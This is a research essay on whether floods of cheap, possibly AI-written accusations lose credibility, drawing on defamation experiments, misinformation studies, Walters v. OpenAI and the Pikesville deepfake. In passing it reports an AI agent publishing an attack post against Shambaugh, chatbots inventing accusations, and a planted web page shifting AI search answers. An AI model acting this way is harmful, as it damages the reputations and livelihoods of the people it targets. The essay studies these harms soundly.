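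Replying "Source?" also does less than it seems to. It shows that the accuser has given no reason to believe the charge, which entitles readers to ignore it, but it doesn't show that the contractor is innocent. Temple describes what a rational person ought to conclude, but the contractor needs to know what his customers will conclude. lucasguesserts observes in *The Bullshit Asymmetry Principle* that "prove it" ought to be enough when an accuser and a sceptic are alone, but that the situation changes when somebody else is listening.

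Li and Bakker's results give some idea of how much the audience matters. The AI notes' advantage was about 10 points among centrist raters but only about one point among right-leaning ones, although both groups judged the same notes. A customer who already believes that builders are crooks may read the contractor's answer and still hire someone else, whoever wrote it.

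## Do readers believe accusations less when they are cheap and common?

The contractor needs to answer more of the 1,000 accusations if his customers believe more of them. Most experiments on this subject use news headlines, but Arbel used accusations, including one that a contractor had paid a bribe.

### When readers know whether liars will pay

Arbel recruited 200 people online and told them about the law in an imaginary state. Half learned that false accusers there, and only false accusers, are likely to be sued and pay substantial damages. The other half learned that false accusers are unlikely to be sued and unlikely to pay much if they are.

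The participants then read four accusations. A newspaper mentioned that a firm's accountant had embezzled money, and a company wrote on social media that a former employee had stolen from it. A businessman accused a contractor on local television. A blogger claimed that a woman was collecting compromising information about the mayor to gain leverage over him. Participants rated how likely each accusation was to be true, from 0 to 100. Of the participants, 186 passed the attention checks.

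| Where the accusation appeared | Average belief when liars are likely to pay | Average belief when liars are unlikely to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 73.5 | 62.7 |
| Television news | 66.1 | 52.8 |
| Blog | 61.1 | 50.9 |
| Social media | 59.2 | 51.8 |

Across the four, belief was 10.4 points higher under the effective law, an increase of 19%. An accusation from an untraceable AI agent belongs in the right-hand column, since nobody can sue whoever is behind it. So the result supports the prediction of Arbel and Mungan's model that readers trust accusations less when lying carries no penalty. But the drop is modest, with belief only about 16% lower than under the effective law.

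When explaining their ratings, participants under the effective law often said that a newspaper or company would not risk a lawsuit by lying. Most of those under the ineffective law did not mention the law. They wrote about the lack of evidence, the accuser's likely motives or the tone of the accusation, and only a few reasoned that weak penalties made a lie more likely. This weakens the idea that readers will discount unpunished accusations on their own, because these participants had read about the weak penalties only minutes earlier. Arbel had no group that was told nothing about the law, so the 10-point gap could come mostly from extra trust under the effective law, with little extra doubt under the ineffective one.

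Average belief also stayed above 50% in every case, even when lying was almost free. Some participants chose 50% because they had no idea, and called the question a toss-up. But putting a stranger's chance of guilt at 50% is damaging. In the earlier contractor example, customers initially thought there was a 5% chance that any given contractor paid bribes. An accusation would have to be 19 times as likely against a guilty contractor as against an innocent one to raise that to 50%. Readers who answer 50% because they don't know are therefore giving an unsupported accusation a lot of weight. One participant under the weak law put the chance that the contractor had paid a bribe at 70%, because "that's just what contractors do".

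### When nobody mentions the law

Telling people about the law may have made them think about something they would normally ignore. So in a second study, Arbel asked 101 Americans and 99 people in the UK to rate four accusations before he mentioned lawsuits. Two came from a local newspaper, one about a politician and one about a private accountant. The others were a colleague's email about a job candidate's expenses and a handwritten note in a coffee shop that called a lawyer a scammer. He told participants only afterwards that the accusations were false, and asked how likely the target would be to win in court.

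People who thought the target had a better chance of winning the lawsuit had also tended to believe the accusation more. The correlation was 0.21, so views about the lawsuit account for only about 4% of the variation in belief. The correlation was between 0.18 and 0.27 for three of the accusations, but only 0.05 for the one against the politician.

This evidence is much weaker than the first study's. Arbel stresses that a correlation can't show that thinking about lawsuits affected what anyone believed. People who give high numbers to every question would produce the same pattern, though he argues that the spread of the answers makes this less of a worry. The significance test also uses 800 pairs of ratings from only 200 people. Participants in both studies were more educated than average and may be more inclined to think about an accuser's incentives.

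The comparison between countries is another reason for caution. Arbel had hoped that differences between the two countries' defamation laws would produce different ratings. But Americans put the target's chance of winning at 76 on average and Britons at 75, so the public was unaware of whatever real differences exist between the laws. He also cites research on food labels in which consumers trusted health claims about equally whether or not the American regulator controlled them. Readers respond to the penalties they think exist, and if AI agents have made lying safer, many people may not know it.

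Neither study varied how many accusations people saw or how many of them were false. Nor did either one involve AI.

### What people learn from a feed that is mostly false

Orchinik (2024), in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, studied news headlines rather than accusations. The large survey experiment randomly gave people a feed of mostly true or mostly false headlines. People made more mistakes, and made them faster, on whichever kind was rarer. After many true headlines they were more likely to believe a false one, and after many false headlines they were more likely to reject a true one.

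*Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports that the pattern held in a second experiment with incentives. In its model of how people reached their decisions, the effect comes from quick intuitions, which work like the starting belief in Bayes' rule. People seem to form a rough sense of how much of what they see is true and use it before thinking about a particular headline.

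Readers do adjust, and can do so within one sitting. In a mostly false feed, they get better at judging false headlines but worse at judging true ones, which is what honest accusers fear. Orchinik also found that the intuitions carry over into new settings, so a customer who has learned from anonymous posts that most accusations are invented might be just as suspicious on a site where most are honest.

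In *From Truth-Oriented to False-Oriented Judgments* (2026), Lee, Jung and Hwang describe a similar shift but interpret it more favorably. They showed 499 people true and false claims about health and science, either in unbroken runs or in a balanced mix. A run of false claims made people more likely to judge later claims false, but also more accurate in their judgments. The researchers call this "adaptive epistemic vigilance".

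Both accounts can be right, because a general increase in doubt can make readers more accurate and still hurt people who tell the truth. If 80 of 100 accusations are false and readers become 20 percentage points less likely to believe each one, they will reject 16 more false accusations and four more true ones, a net gain of 12 correct judgments. But an honest accuser's chance of being believed still falls by 20 points, as much as a liar's.

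Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024), in *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, varied the share of false headlines more finely. In two online experiments, 2,735 Americans each rated the accuracy of about 18 headlines, of which 17%, 33%, 50%, 66% or 83% were false. People who saw more false headlines trusted the news less afterward. The preprint's title listed "skepticism in news judgment" as another effect, but the published title replaces this with "overconfidence", so the loss of trust is the safer finding. That loss is a general attitude, however. Someone can trust the press less without doubting a particular headline more, just as a customer can complain that the internet is full of lies and then believe a post about the contractor. Overconfidence could hurt honest accusers too, if readers who are sure they can spot a fake dismiss the bookkeeper without looking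 at her records.

All these experiments probably make it easier to learn how many claims are false than it would be with accusations. People can often tell from general knowledge that a headline about a vaccine or a president is false, which gives them some idea of how many false headlines they are seeing. They can't use general knowledge to tell whether a contractor in their town bribed an inspector.

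### Absurd accusations can help plausible ones

The kind of falsehood matters as well as the amount. Scientific American's *How Blatantly False Headlines Can Distort What We Believe In* describes five experiments by Orchinik and his colleagues, then awaiting peer review, with nearly 5,500 participants. People who saw feeds in which 58% to 80% of headlines were outlandish or false became more likely to believe unrelated headlines that were false but less outlandish. The effect appeared in both liberals and conservatives, and it also appeared in two experiments where people were only asked to read the first batch of headlines, as they might while scrolling.

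This looks like the opposite of the earlier result, in which false headlines made people more doubtful. Both results could hold if people judge how plausible a headline is by comparing it with what else they have been reading. Readers who see many ordinary falsehoods learn that headlines like these are often wrong, while readers who see absurd ones may come to expect false headlines to look absurd, and so believe one that sounds reasonable.

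If accusations work the same way, Pluto's plan in Stephenson's novel has a flaw, because a moderate charge against Maeve might look quite credible beside thousands of ridiculous ones. A real attacker could exploit this by first calling the contractor a spy and a poisoner and later accusing him of bribing inspectors. Orchinik told the magazine that the effect outside the laboratory depends on how much moderately implausible material is online for people to come across.

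### Hearing that falsehoods are common

Readers who can't recognise false accusations might still hear that they are becoming more common. Such warnings seem to increase doubt, but often about everything. Altay and Acerbi (2023) cite one study in which alarming stories about deepfakes made people more sceptical of both real and fake videos, and another in which hearing public figures talk about fake news reduced belief in true news. They add that nobody has yet shown that such alarm makes people think misinformation is more common.

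Even careful warnings about false news can make people distrust accurate reporting. The University of Zurich's *Interventions against Misinformation also Increase Skepticism toward Reliable Sources* describes survey experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in which fact-checking and media literacy training, which teaches people how to judge news, made people more sceptical of both false and accurate news.

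Thorson (2024), in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, found that most coverage of misinformation explicitly blames social media. In two experiments, people who read such coverage trusted news on social media less and print news more. These results may differ from those of the other studies because coverage that blames one source also suggests where else to get news.

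If warnings make people doubt everything, the bookkeeper is less likely to be believed wherever she takes her story. But if they work as they did in Thorson's experiments, her story becomes less credible on social media and somewhat more credible in a newspaper.

### Suspecting that a machine wrote it

Researchers have studied how people react to AI authorship more often than how they react to accusations, and the results seem to conflict at first. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicions of AI writing in Amazon reviews, summarises much of the earlier work. Across 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, even if they had already suspected it. In one study from before ChatGPT, people likewise preferred news articles labelled as human-written, even though readers had rated the computer-written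 versions more credible when they didn't know which was which.

Readers can distrust AI text even when it is no worse than other text. Their distrust also depends on the setting. The same summary describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people distrust AI text when they believe they are reading a mix of human and machine writing. Most places where people post accusations now fit that description.

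But accusations are seldom labeled as AI-generated, and people seem poor at suspecting AI on their own. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) tested how people judge the sender of an email. Some participants were told whether the sender or an AI had written it. Of the others, some were told only that AI might have been used, and the rest were told nothing about AI. According to the paper's full title, people form "overly positive impressions" of others from their messages, despite the wide use of AI writing tools. This is consistent with Wack and colleagues' survey, in which readers found DC Weekly as credible after it switched to AI as before.

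A label may also lower trust in the writer without making the argument much less persuasive. The chatbots in *Just the Facts* remained persuasive even when people knew their aim. The agent that attacked Shambaugh complained of prejudice against AI contributors, so readers had good reason to think an AI had written the post, yet some sided with it. They could agree that code should be judged on merit without trusting the agent.

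The studies conflict mostly because they measured different things. People think less of a writer when they know the writer used AI, but mostly judge the writer as they otherwise would when they don't know. A reader who distrusts a writer may also still find their evidence or reasoning persuasive. None of these results comes close to showing that readers will reject an unlabelled accusation against a stranger because a machine could have written it.

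Even if readers could detect AI perfectly, discounting accusations written with it would lead them to doubt some true ones and believe some false ones. The bookkeeper may have asked a chatbot to tidy up her account of real payments, while a man with a grudge may have typed his lies himself.

### Seeing the same accusation again

Repetition may instead make accusations more believable. People tend to rate a statement as more truthful when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies published since 1977, with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, which they call small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the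 average repeated statement is rated higher than about 64% of new ones. Results varied considerably between studies, depending partly on what people were doing when they first saw the statement and whether there were clues to its truth.

Seeing a fake headline once can make people more likely to believe it. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, showed people actual fake-news headlines as they had appeared on Facebook. A single exposure made people rate a headline as more accurate, both in the same session and a week later, even when it was labelled as contested by fact-checkers. This effect may be stronger in older readers. Lyons (2023), in *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation*, reanalysed three national surveys with a total of 8,730 respondents and found that familiarity raised belief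 in headlines more among older people.

Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024) argue in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* that whether repetition makes a claim more believable depends on its source. When a source is usually right but makes occasional mistakes, a claim it keeps making is more likely to be true than one it makes once, so believing repeated claims is sensible. When a source mostly lies, the same habit would mislead people, and they should drop it. If this is right, a flood of accusations need not make each one more believable to readers who know about the flood.

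*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* tested whether repetition raises belief less among people who see mostly false headlines. Nearly 5,000 people saw 16 headlines over three rounds and said which they would like, comment on or share. For half of the people, 12 of the 16 were true, and for the other half, 12 were false. Everyone then rated their belief in 18 headlines, six of which they had already seen, on a 100-point scale. Repetition raised belief by 2 points, and the effect was 1.5 points smaller in the mostly false group. For false headlines alone, repetition raised belief by 3.8 points, and the effect was 2.3 points smaller in the mostly false group. According to the abstract, most people in that group showed no such effect, and some seem to have begun treating repetition as a reason for doubt.

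That is encouraging for targets, provided readers notice that the source is bad. It also suggests that familiarity alone is a small danger. Its effect looks too weak to cancel the drop in belief that Arbel found. Belief among Arbel's participants differed by about 10 points depending on the penalty for lying, while repetition moved belief in this experiment by 2 to 4 points. The two experiments used different material, so the comparison is rough.

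A real flood of accusations might affect belief more than the experiments can show. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, noted that almost all earlier studies had repeated a statement three times or fewer. The contractor's accuser can post 1,000 times, although the model that Orchinik and colleagues use predicts that each further repetition adds less. Pillai and Fazio point out that researchers usually repeat a claim word for word and give no source, while in real life people often come across the same claim in different words. AI-written posts would also vary in wording, and they would seem to come from different people.

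The last difference is the most serious. Seeing one stranger's post twice might add a couple of points to a customer's belief. If she thinks five posts come from five witnesses, her belief can rise from 14% to 93%, as in the earlier calculation. People who have learned to distrust a particular source, as they did in the mostly false feed, will not apply that lesson to five accounts they think are separate sources.

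Knowing that a claim is false does not fully protect people from being influenced by it. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein gave people stories in which some statements were explicitly marked as false. Participants later misremembered some of these as true, and the false statements influenced their judgments, whether or not they were distracted while reading. Participants tended to remember statements as true even in an experiment where half of them were false. So a customer who knows that a post is false when reading it may later remember it as true.

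### Accusations against one's own side

In a second experiment, Orchinik and colleagues asked 2,484 people whether they trusted Joe Biden or Donald Trump to tell the truth on important issues, then showed them true and false statements from both men. Repetition was associated with a larger increase in belief when the statement came from the man they trusted, and trust predicted the effect better than anything else the researchers measured. When a politician repeats an accusation, belief in it will therefore increase most among people who already trust that politician.

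This can happen even when people reason carefully. Suppose everyone in a town thinks there is a 5% chance that the mayor takes bribes, and that the opposing party would accuse 90% of guilty mayors. Her supporters think the party would also accuse 60% of innocent mayors, so its accusation raises their estimate only to 7%. Voters who trust the party think it would accuse just 5% of innocent mayors, so their estimate rises to 49%. Both groups use the same formula, and they reach different conclusions only because they disagree about how often the party accuses innocent mayors.

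*Political Scandal: A Theory* (2021), by the political scientists Wioletta Dziuda and William Howell, models two parties deciding whether to keep working with a politician who may have misbehaved. Each party weighs the benefits of doing so against the damage to its own reputation if the suspicion persists. The model produces both real and fake scandals. As the parties become more polarized, scandals become more frequent and less informative to voters, because a party that would gain from its opponent's fall has a reason to make accusations regardless of the facts. A place with many scandals therefore doesn't necessarily have more misconduct than one with few. A scandal that only the opposing party pushes can hurt both parties, and may even improve the accused politician's reputation.

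In this model, an accusation from the politician's own side is much stronger evidence of guilt. Suppose the mayor's party would disown 40% of guilty mayors and only 2% of innocent ones. If it disowns her, voters who were 5% sure she was guilty should become 51% sure. Even if opponents make so many accusations that only their own supporters listen, this one would still count, because her party harms itself by making it.

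*Scandal Fatigue?* (Kumlin and Esaiasson, 2012) examines elections in Western Europe between 1977 and 2007. Scandals became more common in campaigns over those years, and they did less and less damage to voters' satisfaction with democracy. This is one of the few findings about real accusations over decades, but it does not show that voters stopped believing them. People may believe every charge and no longer be surprised by any. For the politician, the result could be much the same whether voters are indifferent or disbelieving. For an honest accuser, indifference is worse in one respect, because better evidence won't help if readers already believe her and don't care.

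Repetition may also make people more tolerant of those who spread smears. *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* replicated earlier research with a larger and newer set of false headlines, and confirmed that people condemn a falsehood less after seeing it several times. If that holds for smears, a flood of them would weaken social disapproval, which is one of the few penalties left for an accuser nobody can sue.

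Unlike a politician, the contractor has no party of loyal supporters who will assume that the charges against him are lies, and most of his customers have no settled opinion about his accusers. Research on politicians may therefore overstate how well readers' doubts about the accusations will protect him. Scientific American cites an estimate that Americans assume even their own party's politicians are dishonest about two fifths of the time.

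### An experiment on accusations

Arbel used accusations but never varied how many were false, while Orchinik and Altay varied how many items were false but used headlines. The missing experiment would show people accusations against private individuals, such as local tradespeople, over several weeks and vary how many were false. One group might see a feed in which 10% of the accusations are false, and another group one in which 80% are. Some readers in each group would later learn which accusations were false, and the rest never would.

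That last comparison would show how quickly readers begin to discount accusations. People in the headline experiments adjusted within a single session, but they could judge many of the headlines themselves. If readers of accusations adjust only when told which ones were false, the adjustment will take far longer in ordinary life.

The researchers would also have to ask about tradespeople whom nobody had accused. Arbel's participants' ratings fell from about 65 to about 55 when lying became safe, but he did not ask them to rate the same accountant or contractor without an accusation. If they would have said 50, the accusation had lost two thirds of its force, but if they would have said 5, it had lost only a sixth. The published ratings fit both possibilities, which are very different for the target. Asking participants whom they would hire would also help, since some people who say 50 would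 still hire the contractor.

To test whether readers doubt some kinds of accusation more than others, the study would include accusations from anonymous accounts, accusations from named former employees, and accusations with a document that readers could check. People who expect targets to be overwhelmed would predict that belief stays high even when 80% of the accusations are false. People who expect a flood to be harmless would predict that readers come to suspect anonymously accused tradespeople only slightly more than those nobody accused. If readers of the mostly false feed doubted documented accusations as much as anonymous ones, or stopped opening the documents, then an honest accuser like the bookkeeper would gain little from having records.

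## Can an accusation do harm without being believed?

Arbel writes that reputational harm comes only from people who believe bad things about others. If he is right, the contractor is safe once his customers stop believing anonymous posts, no matter how many more appear. A Georgia court gave similar weight to disbelief in 2025, when it ruled on the first lawsuit accusing an AI developer of defamation over something its chatbot made up.

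### The ruling in Walters v. OpenAI

AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) describes how Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun-rights site AmmoLand, used ChatGPT in May 2023 to research the Second Amendment Foundation's lawsuit against Washington state's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarised the parts of the complaint that Riehl pasted in. When he gave it a link to the whole document, it replied that it could not open links. After two more attempts, it produced a summary anyway, in which the foundation accused a radio host named Mark Walters of embezzling its money.

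The real complaint did not mention Walters. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, and Walters was one of its spokesmen. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

Walters sued OpenAI, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, Walters had to show that readers could reasonably understand the statement as describing actual facts about him. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the order. The judge asked how a reasonable user in Riehl's position would have understood the text. Such a user knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes produces "flat-out fictional responses" and had seen OpenAI's repeated warnings about mistakes. Riehl had also received replies stating that ChatGPT could not read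 the document and had no information from the period when the foundation filed it. The judge concluded that this user would not have accepted the accusation as fact without trying to verify it.

In Goldman's summary, the output had no defamatory meaning because Riehl did not believe it. The legal test concerns a reasonable reader, though, so Riehl's disbelief mattered as evidence of how such a reader would react. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025), the judge wrote that the lack of defamatory meaning was enough to decide the case, but she gave two more reasons. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, either through carelessness or by knowing that the output was probably false. He also could not recover damages, and had conceded under questioning that he had suffered no actual harm.

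Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, finds the outcome of the case hard to dispute on its facts. She thinks a similar claim would probably struggle in England and Wales, where the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to the claimant's reputation. A falsehood is unlikely to cause such harm if its only reader recognises it as false.

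The ruling gives weaker support to the general claim that disbelief prevents harm. Because Walters conceded that he had lost nothing, the judge never had to consider someone who loses a job over a charge that nobody believes. Riehl also saw the warnings in his conversation with ChatGPT, but anyone who copies an accusation from a chat into a blog post can leave them out. Tedone expects the judge's assumption about reasonable users to become harder to defend as people rely more on AI in their daily work.

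Riehl's disbelief did not stop him from acting either, if Walters's account is right. In California Insider's *He Was the First to Sue AI for Defamation*, Walters says that ChatGPT also produced an official-looking court filing with a false case number, which prompted Riehl to phone the foundation's Alan Gottlieb. (Riehl did not respond to the outlet's requests for comment.) So Riehl, despite his doubts, raised an embezzlement charge with somebody who mattered to Walters's work. Luckily for Walters, Gottlieb knew that the filing was false because it named him as the person suing Walters. A customer who wants to check a bribery story about the contractor has nobody to phone who would know whether it is true.

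### Questions and denials that still hurt

An accuser can also damage someone without claiming anything. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues published experiments on innuendo in which people read headlines about political candidates and then gave their impressions of the candidates. Some headlines were statements that a candidate was involved in something disreputable, some were only questions about whether the candidate was, some were denials, and others were neutral. The questions hurt candidates almost as much as the statements did. Even the denials did some damage, though considerably less.

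Another of the experiments varied the newspaper that the headline supposedly came from. A disreputable source made direct accusations less persuasive, as one would expect if readers discount claims from sources they distrust. It made much less difference to headlines phrased as questions, perhaps because a question gives readers no claim to reject. For example, "Has the contractor ever explained his payments to inspectors?" implies that there were payments without saying so.

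People in these experiments had little information except a headline, so any hint of trouble was bound to strongly affect their judgment. Customers often know just as little about a builder, though voters usually know more about a candidate.

### When people accept the correction

The participants in Wegner's experiments may have suspected that the hints were true. Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, tested what happens when people are sure that an accusation is false. Thorson and Stohler (2018), in *Maladies in the Misinformation Marketplace*, describe one of the three experiments. One randomly assigned group read a news article with a damaging false claim about a candidate, followed by a correction. A second group read the article without the correction, and a third saw neither. The correction eliminated belief in the claim, but people who had read both still rated the candidate lower than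 people who had never seen the claim.

Thorson calls this lingering effect a "belief echo", and found it even when the correction came immediately. The earlier dissertation behind this work, also called *Belief Echoes* (2014), describes two ways the effect can arise. In the first, which is largely unconscious, the bad news makes a stronger impression than the correction does. This affected people regardless of their party. In the second, people accept that the claim is false but consciously infer from its existence that other bad things about the candidate are more likely to be true. They did this more when the claim suited their politics.

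That inference can be reasonable. Suppose 5% of contractors are dishonest, and dishonest ones make more enemies, so that 40% of them face a false accusation at some point, compared with 20% of honest ones. A customer who learns that a contractor has been accused, and knows the accusation is false, should still raise her estimate that he is dishonest from 5% to nearly 10%. But if AI agents pick contractors at random, a false accusation is no evidence of how many enemies a contractor has made, and her estimate should stay at 5%. Abundant accusations could therefore weaken this kind of echo, provided people know where the accusations come from, but it is not obvious that they would weaken the unconscious kind.

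Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler accept that bad news about politicians keeps affecting opinions of them after it is discredited. But in three experiments with good news, participants who learned that something flattering about a politician was untrue punished the politician for it. People therefore do not always keep their first impression. An attacker could still use this effect against the contractor by publishing fake five-star reviews of his work and then exposing them.

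How much an echo matters depends on the decision. A slightly lower opinion of a candidate will rarely change the vote of someone who always supports the same party, but a slightly lower opinion of a builder may be enough to make a customer hire a similar competitor. However, these experiments asked what people thought of politicians and did not test hiring decisions.

Thorson and Stohler use the finding to criticise the "marketplace of ideas", the theory in American free-speech law that good ideas will beat bad ones if the government does not interfere. As they read it, the theory depends on people being able to discard a false idea without any lasting effect on their attitudes. They do not conclude that governments should restrict false political speech, and would have courts consider regulation only when misinformation substantially interferes with people's ability to connect their values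 to how they take part in politics.

Social penalties might discourage some accusers. Two further experiments in *Belief Echoes* found that the public thinks less of politicians who make false claims, though an anonymous accuser avoids that penalty.

### When an innocent target does not sue

Readers can also count a target's response to an accusation against the target. Arbel also asked the 186 participants in his main experiment about the woman whom the blogger accused of trying to gain leverage over the mayor. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that, if she failed to sue the blogger, she was guilty.

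The average was 52.6 where the law made false accusers pay and 16.2 where it was ineffective. That difference of 36 points is more than three times the roughly 10 points by which the law changed belief in the accusations themselves. Participants seem to have reasoned that an innocent woman with a good chance of winning would go to court, so staying out of court looked like an admission.

People have many innocent reasons not to sue, such as expense or a wish to be left alone. Arbel worries that strong defamation law pushes such people into lawsuits they do not want and leaves those who still refuse stigmatised. Walters did sue and, by Goldman's count, faced at least six lawyers from three firms.

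This finding comes from one story, and the question itself suggested the inference to participants. The harm also still depends on belief, because people who draw the inference think she is guilty. But the finding does show that an accusation can hurt someone through what the accused person does next, even if readers found the accusation itself unconvincing.

If an untraceable agent accuses the contractor, readers who understand that he has nobody to sue should think no worse of him for staying out of court, much as participants did under the ineffective law. But readers who assume he could easily find his accuser may treat his inaction as a confession.

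### Acting on an accusation that is probably false

A gatekeeper may reasonably act against someone she thinks is innocent, just as a parent may avoid a childminder over a story that is probably false. Suppose a property developer is choosing between a contractor and a rival who charges $5,000 more. If the builder she hires bribes inspectors, she will lose $400,000 in repairs and fines. She puts the chance of this at 5% for the rival and 7% for the contractor, because she has read anonymous accusations against him, though she mostly discounts them. The extra two percentage points add $8,000 to her expected loss, which is more than the $5,000 she would save by hiring him, so she has reason to choose the rival.

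| | Contractor | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of bribery, in her view | 7% | 5% |
| Expected loss | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| Extra price | $0 | $5,000 |
| Total | $28,000 | $25,000 |

She hires the rival, although she is 93% sure that the contractor is honest. Without the accusations, he would have won the job on price. With these figures, anything that raises her estimate of the chance that he is dishonest by more than 1.25 percentage points would lose him the job.

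The accusations still had to change her mind a little. But when a manager chooses on a company's behalf, the contractor can lose the job even if the accusations don't change the manager's mind at all. Suppose she ignores them and thinks each builder has a 5% chance of being corrupt. If she hires the rival and the rival turns out to be corrupt, nobody can say that she ignored a warning. If she hires the contractor and he turns out to be corrupt, she may be fired. If being fired would cost her $100,000, the 5% risk is an expected loss of $5,000. His lower price would save the company $5,000, but she doesn't get to keep that money, so hiring the rival is safer for her.

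The manager may also worry about what other people believe. Arbel cites experiments in which people discounted a biased, defamatory publication but expected it to influence others. Psychologists call this the third-person effect. The manager could likewise drop the contractor because she thinks her clients will believe the posts, when all of those clients might doubt the posts themselves and only expect others to believe them.

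If every builder in town faced similar accusations, customers would have less reason to take this kind of precaution, because hiring a different builder would not protect them. The contractor is in trouble when the accusations single him out, and an attacker with a grudge or a competing business will make sure they do.

### The principal in Baltimore County

In January 2024 a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Eiswert denied making them, and his union suggested early on that someone had used AI to fake the recording. The school system put him on leave while it investigated. He received threats, police guarded his house, and the school received a large number of angry calls.

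In late April, more than three months after the recording appeared, police announced that it was a fake and arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien. They alleged that he had made it to retaliate against Eiswert, who had been looking into his handling of school money. Eiswert did not return as Pikesville's principal and later became principal of another school in the county. In 2025 Darien accepted a plea deal without admitting guilt and received a four-month jail sentence.

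Much of the harm here came from people believing the recording. Those who threatened Eiswert presumably thought the voice was his, and some officials may have too. The case therefore can't show how a gatekeeper treats a recording that she thinks is fake. But even a cautious official who doubted the recording would have had reason to put him on leave. Parents would want an explanation if she left him in charge and the recording proved genuine, while Eiswert would suffer most of the harm if she removed him and it proved fake.

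Eiswert's denial could not settle the matter, and investigators needed time to examine the recording and trace its source. By the time he was cleared in April, he had already faced threats and spent months under suspicion.

### Software that passes an accusation on

Software can also pass on an accusation, or act on it, before anyone has judged whether it is true. A search assistant can accurately report that the contractor "has faced allegations of bribery" on the basis of one anonymous post. A customer who would have dismissed the post may take the summary more seriously, because the allegation no longer appears to come from one stranger. An automated screening tool could drop him from a list of bidders before anyone saw his name.

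One informal test suggests that a single web page can be enough to change such an answer. In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain described publishing a page on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a championship that did not exist. Within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating his claim, though Anthropic's Claude did not.

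Germain wrote about a subject that no other page covered, and he was praising himself rather than accusing someone else. Developers might build their systems to treat serious accusations more carefully, and Shambaugh found that several chatbots broke off when he asked about his own case. But of the 20 or so pages about the contractor, perhaps none mentions inspectors, so an accuser's page could be the only source on whether he bribes them.

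AI systems also make up accusations without drawing on a malicious page, as ChatGPT did with Walters. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, sued Google over an AI-generated search summary that falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts as a result. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but they describe the kind of loss that was missing from Walters's case. Some of those customers may have believed the summary, while others may only have preferred an installer that faced no such accusation.

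The target may not know about the accusation. Tedone points out that AI answers vary from user to user, even for similar questions, which makes it hard to establish who has seen what. The contractor can search for his own name every morning and never see what a customer sees. If he does find out, the ruling in Walters may make it harder to hold the developer responsible. Goldman observes that if warnings about errors are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind have no future. According to AEI, a newspaper that printed a chatbot's invention would be easier to sue than the chatbot's maker, because a journalist who relied on such a source without checking it would be negligent.

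### Leaving public life

Readers' disbelief does not help a target who has already given up. In a survey of 4,248 American adults that the Pew Research Center published in 2017, 27% said they had decided not to post something online after seeing other people harassed. They were reacting to attacks on others, so their decision did not depend on what anyone believed about them.

UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists surveyed journalists around the world in 2020, and 73% of the women who responded had experienced online violence in their work. In response, 30% of the women censored themselves on social media, 20% withdrew from all online interaction, 4% quit their jobs, and 2% gave up journalism.

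Anyone who heard about the survey could take part, so women who had suffered abuse may have been more likely to answer. "Online violence" also covers much more than accusations. A quarter of the women had received threats of physical violence, which would make most people think about leaving even if nobody had smeared them. The figures therefore don't show how many would have withdrawn because of accusations alone.

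Both surveys predate ChatGPT. In a later survey, which UN Women published in December 2025, nearly one in four of the women who answered, including journalists, activists and human rights defenders, reported abuse that involved AI. That figure doesn't show whether AI drives more people out. To find out, researchers would have to compare these women with women who faced similar abuse written by people, and many targets could not tell which kind they had received.

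## What happened when complaint and tip volumes rose sharply

A regulator that invites complaints has to do something with each one, whereas readers can ignore an accusation. When complaints rise sharply, the regulator's records may show whether the extra volume overloaded its staff, made them harder to convince, or both. Overloaded staff take longer or check a smaller share of complaints, while staff who have begun to discount accusations require more evidence before looking into one. Overload often leads staff to require more evidence, since accepting fewer complaints is the quickest way to shorten the queue.

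AI's contribution to any rise in complaints or tips is difficult to measure. Few organizations that screen complaints and tips ask accusers whether they used AI, and the people who blame it most loudly often have an interest in whether it is to blame.

### Twenty reports for one real flaw

The clearest case is curl, a free program that moves data across the internet and that many other programs rely on. People who send the project security reports are claiming that its code has a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. These are accusations against code rather than smears, but the maintainers have to check them much as an investigator checks tips. From April 2019 the project paid a bounty for each real vulnerability.

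In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025), who founded curl and still leads it, wrote that by his count about 5% of the security reports curl had received that year, as of July, were genuine, a much lower share than in earlier years. Each report took three or four members of the seven-person security team between half an hour and three hours each. On those figures, the team spent between 30 and 240 person-hours for each genuine report.

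The curl project was receiving only about two reports a week, but each took so long to disprove that they exhausted its small team. Stenberg classed only about a fifth of the reports as "AI slop", so most of the false ones were not obviously written by a chatbot. Some of their writers may have used AI less clumsily, but people were sending curl bad reports long before they had chatbots to help.

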